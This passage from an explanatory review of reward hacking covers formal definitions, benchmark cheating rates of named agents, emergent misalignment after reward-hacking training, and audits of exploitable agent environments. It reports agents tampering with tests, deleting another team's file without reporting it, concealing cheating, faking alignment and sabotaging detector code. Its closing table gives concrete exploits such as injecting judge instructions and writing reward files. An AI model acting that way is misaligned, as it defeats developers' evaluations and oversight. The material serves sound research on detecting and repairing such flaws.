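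The definition covers whether optimisation could make things worse, but not how much worse or how likely a learning algorithm is to get there. Under this definition, a proxy that gets the order of two almost equally good policies wrong is as hackable as the CoastRunners score. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through, and they acknowledge that it is conservative. They also show that the result still holds if one considers only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy.

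*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. A proxy qualifies as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

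If this is true of an optimal policy for the proxy, the proxy is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

The definition fits the boat race well. Among people trying to win, those who hit more targets plausibly also get further, because the targets lie along the route. The correlation breaks down once an agent spends all its time in a lagoon that racers seldom visit. A designer can therefore check a proxy against ordinary behaviour, find nothing wrong, and still get a bad result from optimising it.

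But whether a policy counts as reward hacking under this definition depends on the base policy. Compared with a boat that drifts at random, the circling boat may not count, since neither finishes. The definition also uses a policy's average true reward, which can hide individual failures. Suppose a language model fixes 50% of bugs before training. After training, it fixes 60% and tampers with the tests in another 20% of cases. Its average true reward has risen, so it isn't reward hacking by this definition, although anyone who received one of the fake fixes would say it was.

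### Sudden changes as agents improve

Neither definition lets us predict when an agent will find a hack. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in 2022 in four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in road traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game River Raid. They wrote the proxy rewards by hand to compare them with a known true reward. In one traffic task, the true reward was based on how short commutes were, and the proxy was based on the cars' average speed. In the epidemic task, one proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The insulin proxy included the patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment.

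They then varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

In some settings the change was abrupt. With a small network, the controlled cars in the traffic task merged onto a highway and traffic flowed reasonably well. Above a certain size, the network learned to stop the controlled cars so that cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, because most cars were on the highway, but commutes became much longer for drivers stuck behind the stationary cars. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern during training, in which the proxy and true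 rewards rise together, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A researcher who stopped before the collapse would have good but misleading evidence that the proxy worked.

Better optimisation can expose faults in the simulator as well as in the reward. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, learned to cartwheel and earned so much more reward than earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

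### Cheating rates in late 2026

Two recent benchmarks measure how often language-model agents cheat, and they give very different rates. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built one of the benchmarks after its researchers noticed agents taking shortcuts on freelance jobs. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew that an agent might, for instance, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

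*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks from ten categories, including mathematics, software engineering, protein design and board games. Most tasks contain a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating. In one, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and the image's metadata gives the location of a file with the coordinates. Trying to open the file counts as cheating, but noticing the metadata doesn't.

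In another task, a manager wants to assess the agent's skill at designing a protein that binds to a target, and a leftover log shows where a colleague's designs are. After seven rejected designs, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work because doing so would misrepresent its own abilities, but its next command opened the colleague's file.

The other benchmark, part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the tracker in December 2026. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and each model attempts every scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The tests check whether agents tamper with the scorer, cross a boundary they should respect, or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.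 One agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

The table gives cheating rates, in per cent, for the three models that appear in both sets of results. The Gray Swan figures are those reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Gray Swan | Phan and colleagues |
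|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | 75 |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two models on both benchmarks, but which of those two cheated more depends on the benchmark. The difference between benchmarks looks even larger for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, while Phan and colleagues report 47% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of that gap may be a real improvement between the two versions.

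Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary, while Phan and colleagues chose hard ones to see what agents do when honest work is difficult. In their mathematical tasks, agents have to prove an open conjecture and can find a claimed proof by following a link. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cheat in 62% of these tasks. The ten categories are weighted equally, so this one contributes 6.2 percentage points to the model's overall rate of 11.2%. The model's rate was zero in five of the other nine categories.

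CheatBench also counts failed attempts to cheat. An agent that looks for the reference answer but gets no benefit from it receives the same mark as one that copies it. The benchmark therefore measures willingness to cheat more than reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires a high proxy reward. One of the ten categories, sycophancy, measures how far a model moves its probability estimate towards the user's opinion, and doesn't count cheating.

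It can also be hard to decide what the user has forbidden. Phan and colleagues mostly leave this to common sense, as in a job interview where nobody lists every prohibited action. They argue that an explicit ban would test whether the model follows instructions and would hint that somebody is checking. But reading an existing proof can be acceptable in other circumstances, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how often agents cheat. In earlier work, the prompt for a chess task was to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to work independently often reduced cheating too, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the reminder.

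The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its commands, also affects the cheating rate. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at an average rate of 41.6% across nine categories with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed between harnesses (51.7% and 49.2%). A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness on particular tasks.

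Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't easily work out how much each difference contributes. Neither benchmark estimates how often agents cheat in everyday use. Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that Gray Swan justifies testing small tasks by arguing that cheating on them suggests worse problems where the stakes are higher.

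### Do more capable models still hack more?

The 2022 experiments suggest that more capable agents should cheat more, but the evidence from language models is mixed. In tests by Phan and colleagues, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models from the same companies and were less likely to cheat after finding one. Better exploration is one way ability could increase cheating, because an agent has to explore its surroundings to find a hack.

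But the size of the increase varies greatly between developers. In the four tasks that Phan and colleagues used for this comparison, the published cheating rates average about 56% for GPT-5 and a little over 60% for GPT-6 Astra, while Google's models rise from 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The direction of the change between the two OpenAI models also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra cheated far more than GPT-5 in protein design (70% against 5%) and far less in creative writing (35% against 95%).

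Across companies, the strongest models are often among those that cheat least. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's test. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no simple link between capability and cheating. It ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the stronger models were not more likely to cheat, and that AISI attributes the differences mainly to how developers trained and aligned the models. When asked afterwards, models admitted to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because it used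 another language model to detect cheating, and that model can miss cases.

A comparison of two related models also suggests that training affects how often agents exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extensive reinforcement learning, exploited the shortcuts substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

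These results are consistent with Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who made agents more capable while leaving the faulty reward in place. A company that releases a stronger model has usually also changed its training, and may have worked specifically on reducing cheating. The model's greater ability can make it better at finding hacks while its training makes it less inclined to use them. The current rates don't separate these two effects, and they give no reason to expect a more capable model to behave well in a faulty environment without training to do so.

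### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Language models carry more over from one situation to another than the boat-racing agent, which doesn't become dangerous in other games by learning to circle in a lagoon. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports such carryover in a model trained at Anthropic. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its models, choosing ones where cheating was possible. One hack was to end the test program early with an exit code that the verifier treats as success, so that a broken solution passes.

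The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to behave badly in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests, though nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with imaginary criminals, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear aligned. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one example, in which the model reasoned that it should hide its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers and say that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, producing a weaker detector than it could have.

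After further training on human feedback, a standard way of making chatbots helpful and harmless, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed this. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating.

Another remedy changed the instructions and left the hacks in place. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating produced the most misalignment. The researchers' explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, which doesn't happen if the rewarded behaviour is permitted. Inoculation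 doesn't repair the environment, so the model's score there remains just as inflated.

The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often, since the researchers supplied the hacks and picked environments where they would work. Phan and colleagues cite a later experiment with a similar result. In 2026, Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained agents on deliberately vulnerable environments, and the agents attacked other organisations' systems in simulations to get more reward. Phan and colleagues also report that Anthropic rolled back one of its training runs in 2026. The agents had started writing to reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and had learned to earn a reward for honesty by filling their answers with disclaimers.

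## How common are exploitable flaws in today's agent environments?

In the Anthropic experiment, the researchers chose environments where cheating was possible. Several groups have measured how often ordinary environments have such flaws. The largest audits find serious flaws in about 15 to 25% of tasks, but the audits count different things, and published rates for a single benchmark can range from under 1% to over 40%.

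### Accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work

A verifier can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means that it passes incorrect work, and false rejection means that it fails correct work. Following Gupta and Joshi, let a be the share of incorrect outputs that pass and b the share of correct outputs that fail. A model that truly solves a fraction p of the tasks then has an expected score of

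score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1). A model that solves 30% of the tasks scores 41%, and one that solves 60% scores 62%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21, and even a perfect model could score only 90%. The ranking can also change, because models differ in how often the verifier accepts their wrong outputs. If it accepts 60% of the weaker model's wrong outputs, that model scores 69%, above the stronger model's 62%.

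The same errors distort the reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats them as random noise and derives a correction that makes the reward right on average. With the rates above, the corrected reward would be about 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. A correct output would then receive 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 on average, and an incorrect output would average 0.

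Real test suites don't fail at random, though. If the tests for a task never check a certain case, they accept the same wrong program every time, and the model can learn to write it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how much harm this does, using short Python exercises whose standard tests are known to miss errors. Training on the leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points, and the share of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat during training. A leak therefore doesn't always lead to reward hacking. But a short exercise offers few ways to cheat, so the result may not apply to agents that can explore a whole computer system.

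A developer can't count on noticing the problem from the training data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a model's outputs and the verifier's verdicts are not enough, in general, to detect errors the verifier has accepted, so someone has to check at least some outputs by other means.

A false rejection gives the agent no reward for a correct solution. If the verifier rejects every correct solution to a task, the agent can earn reward only for incorrect ones.

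### Two audits of benchmarks

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from known problems in agent benchmarks. They applied it by hand to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven had graders that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

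The effect on scores varied widely. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing the work. KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random test inputs never varied in shape or memory layout. The web-browsing benchmark WebArena overstated performance by at most 5.2 points. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, understated performance. Changes to websites since its release had broken 13 of its 46 web-browser tasks, so one leading agent scored 28 points too low on that part. The "seven out of ten" figure gives each benchmark the same weight, and Zhu and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their popularity.

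Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a language model to check tasks on a much larger scale. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent collects each task's files, and another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the grading. Typical faults are a prompt for sorted records when the tests accept only one unstated order, instructions to use a program missing from the system, and a grader that fails a correct answer because of a blank line at the end.

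ABA found at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in a further 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use, and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, which often need complicated grading. Many of the 168 benchmarks are sets of questions with fixed answers, and most are not reinforcement learning environments in the usual sense.

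In ABA, a major issue is one that makes a task unsolvable, such as conflicting instructions, so the audit is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent can hack. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed flagged tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular set of command-line tasks, average scores rose by 9.6%. We would expect this if the flagged tasks mostly reject good work, but removing tasks that are merely hard would also raise scores.

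Human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partly correct findings. ABA also misses problems. It found 14 of the 21 issues for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had independently proposed repairs, or 17 counting partial matches. These runs also had access to records of agents attempting the tasks, whereas the large audit relied mostly on reading the files, which tends to reveal fewer major issues.

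### Agents that researchers told to cheat

ABA looks for defects by inspection, whereas Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Fewshot, looked for them by attacking the tasks. In *Terminal Wrench*, they gave 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, but did not show the agents the verifier's code. After more than 40,000 trials, they had 395 candidate tasks. They attacked these again, more thoroughly, and released the 331 confirmed cases as a data set of the same name.

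In about 60% of the successful hacks, the agent wrote something that passed every test but contained no real logic. In one task, the agent had to write a program that diagnoses failing disks. Its program ignored the diagnostic data and printed health reports based on whether the file's name contained "healthy" or "failing". Other agents fabricated the expected output, exploited loose wording in the instructions or replaced system tools. Many tasks had several independent weaknesses, so fixing one would have left the others open.

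The same group has since published two more counts, in Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, and Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Both papers are mainly about repairing verifiers.

| Count | Tasks audited | Hackable tasks | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
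| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 of 89 |

The larger total of 1,968 counts 108 overlapping tasks twice. The difference in hackable tasks is harder to explain, because all three papers report the same 3,632 successful hacks. The June and October counts both include 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, and differ only for the Terminal-Bench family, with 85 in June and 171 in October. The October total of 409 is also higher than the 395 candidates in April, so it can't simply be the list before confirmation. The choice of count makes little difference for the whole collection, but the share of hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is either 15% or 53%, depending on which count is used.

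All these counts depend on a language model that judged whether each passing run was a hack or an honest solution. It classed 75% of 4,848 passing runs as hacks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in almost half of its passing runs, despite the instruction to cheat, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 2%. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a reported hack and found no false alarms. If those 49 are typical, the true share of false alarms could be as high as 6%. The check did not measure how many hacks the judge missed.

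### Wrong patches in code environments

Comparing a bug fix with the correct patch that the project's developers have already written is often a better test than asking a model's opinion. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) runs suspicious patches and the developers' patch on the same inputs and compares the results.

Rajan's main sample consists of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real Python projects. An attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference patch, and was asked to write up to three patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of those it had written the correct fix. Rajan counts the other 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the sample, as hackable.

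This rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. A patch can differ from the reference on an obscure input and still be a valid fix. Rajan therefore also gives a stricter rate, which counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Any difference (% of tasks) | Difference on a described input (% of tasks) |
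|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference patch | 32.0 | 10.2 |

An agent in training wouldn't normally see the reference patch, so the last row is the closest to its situation. In that setting, 31% of the patches that passed the tests were copies of the correct fix, even though the attacker was told not to fix the bug. A small bug may have only one short fix, and the model may also remember the published one. An audit that treated every passing attack as a hack would have counted these correct fixes as flaws in the tests. The sample is small and comes from only two projects, so the exact percentages may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

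Rajan also checked whether weak tests inflate published scores. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks with the same difficulty rating. Sonnet 5.5 can only hack a task whose tests it can pass, and such tasks tend to be easier for all models, which explains most of the gap. A modest effect remained after Rajan adjusted for this and pooled three runs of the attack.

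Rajan then audited data from agents that nobody had told to cheat. The developers of the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B had fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts at bug fixes, which they kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes. On an input described in the bug report, 19.4% of them behaved differently from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The rate of wrong fixes was 5.4% in a second public training set and 2.3% in a third.

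Some of these wrong fixes were clearly written to pass the tests. One patch added a special exception for the exact case that the test checked. Others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as a random sampler that returned its items unshuffled. A model trained on this data learns from both kinds, because both passed the tests.

### What surfaced only during training

Training can expose flaws that an audit misses, because an audit tries a fixed number of attacks while a model in training keeps searching for reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a language model in 147 environments, working in teams of up to nine agents. The company had audited the environments beforehand but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training.

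Every one to three days, the researchers searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of trouble, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also reconstructed the work behind the three best scores in each environment. A large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score was another warning sign, because it often meant that agents had found an answer that always earned some credit. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for a type of program code. An interpreter that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions got exactly that score.

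The table lists most of the classes of flaw they found. An environment can appear in several rows.

| Class of flaw | Environments with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed reference answers, hidden tests or grading criteria | 60 |
| Crashes, time-outs or memory limits ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader made mistakes, or the task was broken | 34 |
| Teammates interfered with one another's files or grading | 24 |
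| Safeguards blocked honest work, or limits hid results | 23 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Agents used existing software for work they had to do themselves | 15 |
| Agents could find the solution in files, code history or online | 14 |
| The reward favoured activity for its own sake, or passive play | 11 |
| A language model acting as grader failed to give a usable verdict | 11 |

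Zarov and colleagues first found many of these classes in the agents' sessions rather than by reading the code. One agent that had to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the public test programs in a table. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. The environment already graded each compiler on altered copies of the programs to defeat such tables, but the alterations were too superficial to stop this one.

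Agents also found other loopholes after researchers closed one. In one set of bug-fixing tasks, agents could find the fix in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it from the history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project's code or the fix from the internet. The average reward was 0.58 in these sessions, compared with 0.05 in the rest.

Some problems were not caused by faulty code. In a simulation of betting on past cricket matches, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, while the market odds implied a win rate of 57.5%. The model may have memorized some results during its earlier training on text.

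Crashes matter because an environment may record a failed session as a reward of zero. For example, if a server runs out of memory whenever an agent tests its program on a large file, the agent gets zero however good its program is, and it learns to avoid thorough testing. Zarov and colleagues warn that these false zeros bias learning, rather than just adding noise, because they depend on what the agent does.

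These counts can't be converted into a percentage of flawed tasks, because the number of fixes depends partly on how hard the company looked, and one fix may affect a single task or thousands. The counts do show that an audit before training can miss many flaws. Many of the environments were public, and other developers also use them.

### Environments built by AI

Companies want more environments than experts can write by hand, so some now have language models build them. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system that turns research papers into tasks with automatic scoring. One agent writes the environment, another independently reproduces the paper's method in it, and a third reviews the result. In the main run, all three agents used Claude Opus 5, and the system accepted 180 of the 213 environments it started.

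Seventy-nine percent of the accepted environments had failed at least one check and needed repair. A language model then sorted the building agent's descriptions of its repairs. In 66% of these descriptions, a check could not detect the failure it was meant to catch, and in 63% the instructions were wrong or incomplete. In 54%, a check had inspected a different copy of the code, and 37% described score gains made without doing the intended work.

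The 79% figure describes drafts, so it isn't comparable to the share of flawed tasks in a published benchmark. Some flaws remained after the repairs. Wang, Yi and colleagues ran four models on 120 of the finished environments, giving each model a series of three sessions per environment. In 22 of the 480 series, the record showed the agent opening held-out test material or another run's results. Excluding these series changed no model's median score by more than 0.006, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is the target.

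### Why the rates are so far apart

Telling agents to cheat shows what a task permits. It gives a higher rate of hackable tasks than ordinary runs would, and the rate rises with the number of attempts because one success is enough to class a task as hackable. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a hack, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Rajan's attacks with Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each of three runs, but 35 across all three.

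This also makes it hard to tell whether newer benchmarks are safer. Rajan found a hack for only 2 of 62 tasks in the more recent Terminal-Bench 4.1. But the attacker made two attempts per task, one with the tests hidden and one with them visible, while the audit behind Terminal Wrench averaged more than 20 trials per task.

Audits of ordinary runs measure how much of the work that agents submit is wrong. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8%). Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on its public leaderboard, Rajan confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. These patches came from the 103 tasks that remained after Rajan had excluded others or fixed their tests, so the 0.9% figure leaves out some of the weakest tests.

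*TestJack* (2026) audits the same kind of passing run and reports a much higher rate for DeepSWE, 43.5%. Its agents use the task's prompt to write new tests for requirements that a patch may violate. Rajan initially found a similar proportion, with 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) behaving differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Two model reviewers then agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 (0.9% of all the patches), found 20 harmless and was unsure about 15. Much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% may therefore come from how much proof each audit requires. TestJack's new tests can themselves be wrong, which would make its rate too high, and Rajan's procedure probably discards some real errors.

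The studies also count different things. Zhu and colleagues count benchmarks, ABA counts tasks, and Zarov and colleagues count environment repositories with fixes. BenchJack, another automated auditor, counts individual flaws and found 219 in ten benchmarks. Even studies of the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, measure different things. Agents told to cheat could hack between 13 and 47 of its 89 tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses defects of all kinds in 28 tasks, including tasks that needed more memory or disk space than the benchmark allowed. Rajan replayed 142 passing runs from the leaderboard and found that 4 were wrong, even though Rajan had chosen mostly tasks with thin tests. Many tasks can be hackable while few passes are wrong, because most agents on a leaderboard are trying to solve the task.

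Training can bring the two rates closer together. An agent rewarded by the verifier can learn to cheat without being told to, because each accidental success makes the hack more likely next time. The rate under attack is therefore the more useful warning for a developer who is about to train on an environment, while the rate in ordinary runs is a better guide to how far a published score is wrong.

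### How reliable were the model judges?

Language models made most of the decisions in these audits, and their reliability varied with the decision. Recognising a hack is fairly easy when the agent's reasoning is visible. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked. With the full record, it rated a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest run about 97% of the time. Without the agent's comments and reasoning, this fell to 92%. The difference was larger at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, where GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks with the full record and only 44% without the reasoning.

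Judges did much worse at predicting what a program would do. In Rajan's audit, a model had to decide whether a new test would block a known hack, and Rajan then ran the test. Of the 61 positive verdicts that running the test could settle, 30 were wrong. Many of the bad tests also rejected the correct patch. Even when Rajan had the system discard such tests beforehand, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong.

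No person checked Rajan's rates of wrong fixes in the training data. A second model reviewed the 169 suspicious patches from the first training set and agreed with the first reviewer on 79% of them. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviewers must call a patch wrong, and 10.5% if only one must. All the reviewers were Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes.

Human experts also rated resistance to shortcuts lower than models did in the review of Scale AI's environments. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave an average of 4.09, and three model judges gave the same 90 environments an average of 4.67. Only one expert rated each environment, and the experts, unlike the models, had seen summaries of how agents scored. One expert noticed that an environment supplied details that would let a solution look up what it was supposed to estimate. The environment had passed every automated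 check, but Wang, Yi and colleagues accepted that this was a defect.

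## How can an environment be checked and repaired?

Developers can find some flaws without a human or model judge. They can run a few very simple agents and confirm that a known correct solution passes before paying for an agent that searches for ways to cheat.

### Agents that can't do the task

The easiest check is to run an agent that acts at random. In the five by five gridworld, it needs about 107 moves on average to reach the goal, compared with 8 for the shortest route. With a limit of 100 moves, it succeeds more than half the time, so a trained agent's success rate of 60% would show very little about its skill. This check can reveal tasks that need hardly any skill, but not flaws that take several particular steps to exploit. It is also nearly useless on command-line tasks, because random text is seldom a valid command.

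Running an agent that does nothing reveals verifiers that pass by default. The best-documented case is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues explain that the grader checks the final state of the database and, for some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's answers. An empty response therefore passes any task that requires no database change and no specific text.

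In the paper that introduced the benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024), GPT-4o solved 35.2% of the airline tasks, less than the 38% that an idle agent passes. Some more capable models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven fell below that level, including GPT-5 at 30% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 32%. These models may have solved tasks that an idle agent fails, but their total scores don't show how many of their passes came from tasks that required no action.

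The benchmark measures consistency as the share of tasks that an agent passes in all k attempts, which makes the problem worse. GPT-4o passed over 60% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but under 25% in all eight attempts, whereas the idle agent still passes 38% of the airline tasks for any k.

Running a fixed sequence of actions identifies tasks that an agent can pass without looking at them. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it has, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that 30 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark of everyday computer use, count as solved if the agent's last action is to declare failure. The blind StarCraft policies were a learned version of this check. A fixed sequence misses any flaw that an agent has to exploit differently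 in each task.

### A known solution has to pass

Running a reference solution takes more work, because somebody has to write one, but it catches broken or impossible tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of language models, describes a strict form of this check for bug-fixing tasks. The tests for the bug must fail before the reference patch and pass after it, while all other tests must pass both times. Xiaomi requires the same outcome in eight reruns.

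Running each test several times matters because some tests fail at random. A test that wrongly fails one run in three has only a 4% chance of passing eight times in a row, but one that wrongly fails one run in ten has a 43% chance.

A reference solution shows that at least one correct answer passes the tests, but other correct answers may still fail and wrong ones may pass. Xiaomi therefore has a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent works out what the task requires, examines each patch and the record of how the first agent wrote it, and compares its verdict with the test results. If the two disagree, the task gets further review. This check can find both kinds of error, but it again relies on a model judge, which can make mistakes.

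### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

An agent told to look for shortcuts can find flaws that no fixed script would. BenchJack, built by Wang, Li and colleagues, uses a coding agent to check whole benchmarks in three stages. First, the agent reads the benchmark's code, works out how scoring runs, and marks every point where a tested model's output reaches the grader. It then searches for eight classes of flaw and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it writes, runs and revises a program meant to score as highly as possible without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way, without first changing the benchmark's code, and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

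| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share a system | In SWE-bench Verified, a patch can include a settings file that the test software loads automatically and that marks every test as passed |
| Answers come with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| The grader runs the agent's text as code | In AgentBench, an answer can replace the function that compares answers |
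| A model acting as judge can take orders from the answer | In WebArena, an answer can include an instruction to mark it correct |
| Loose matching of text | In WebArena, one answer listing every number from 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" matches many reference answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | In MLE-bench, an error inside the grader produces a missing score, which doesn't count as a failure |
| The grader trusts files the agent could have written | In FrontierSWE, an agent can write its own reward file in advance |
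| Unnecessary permissions | In AgentBench, an agent that gets code to run in the grader can go on to control the host computer |

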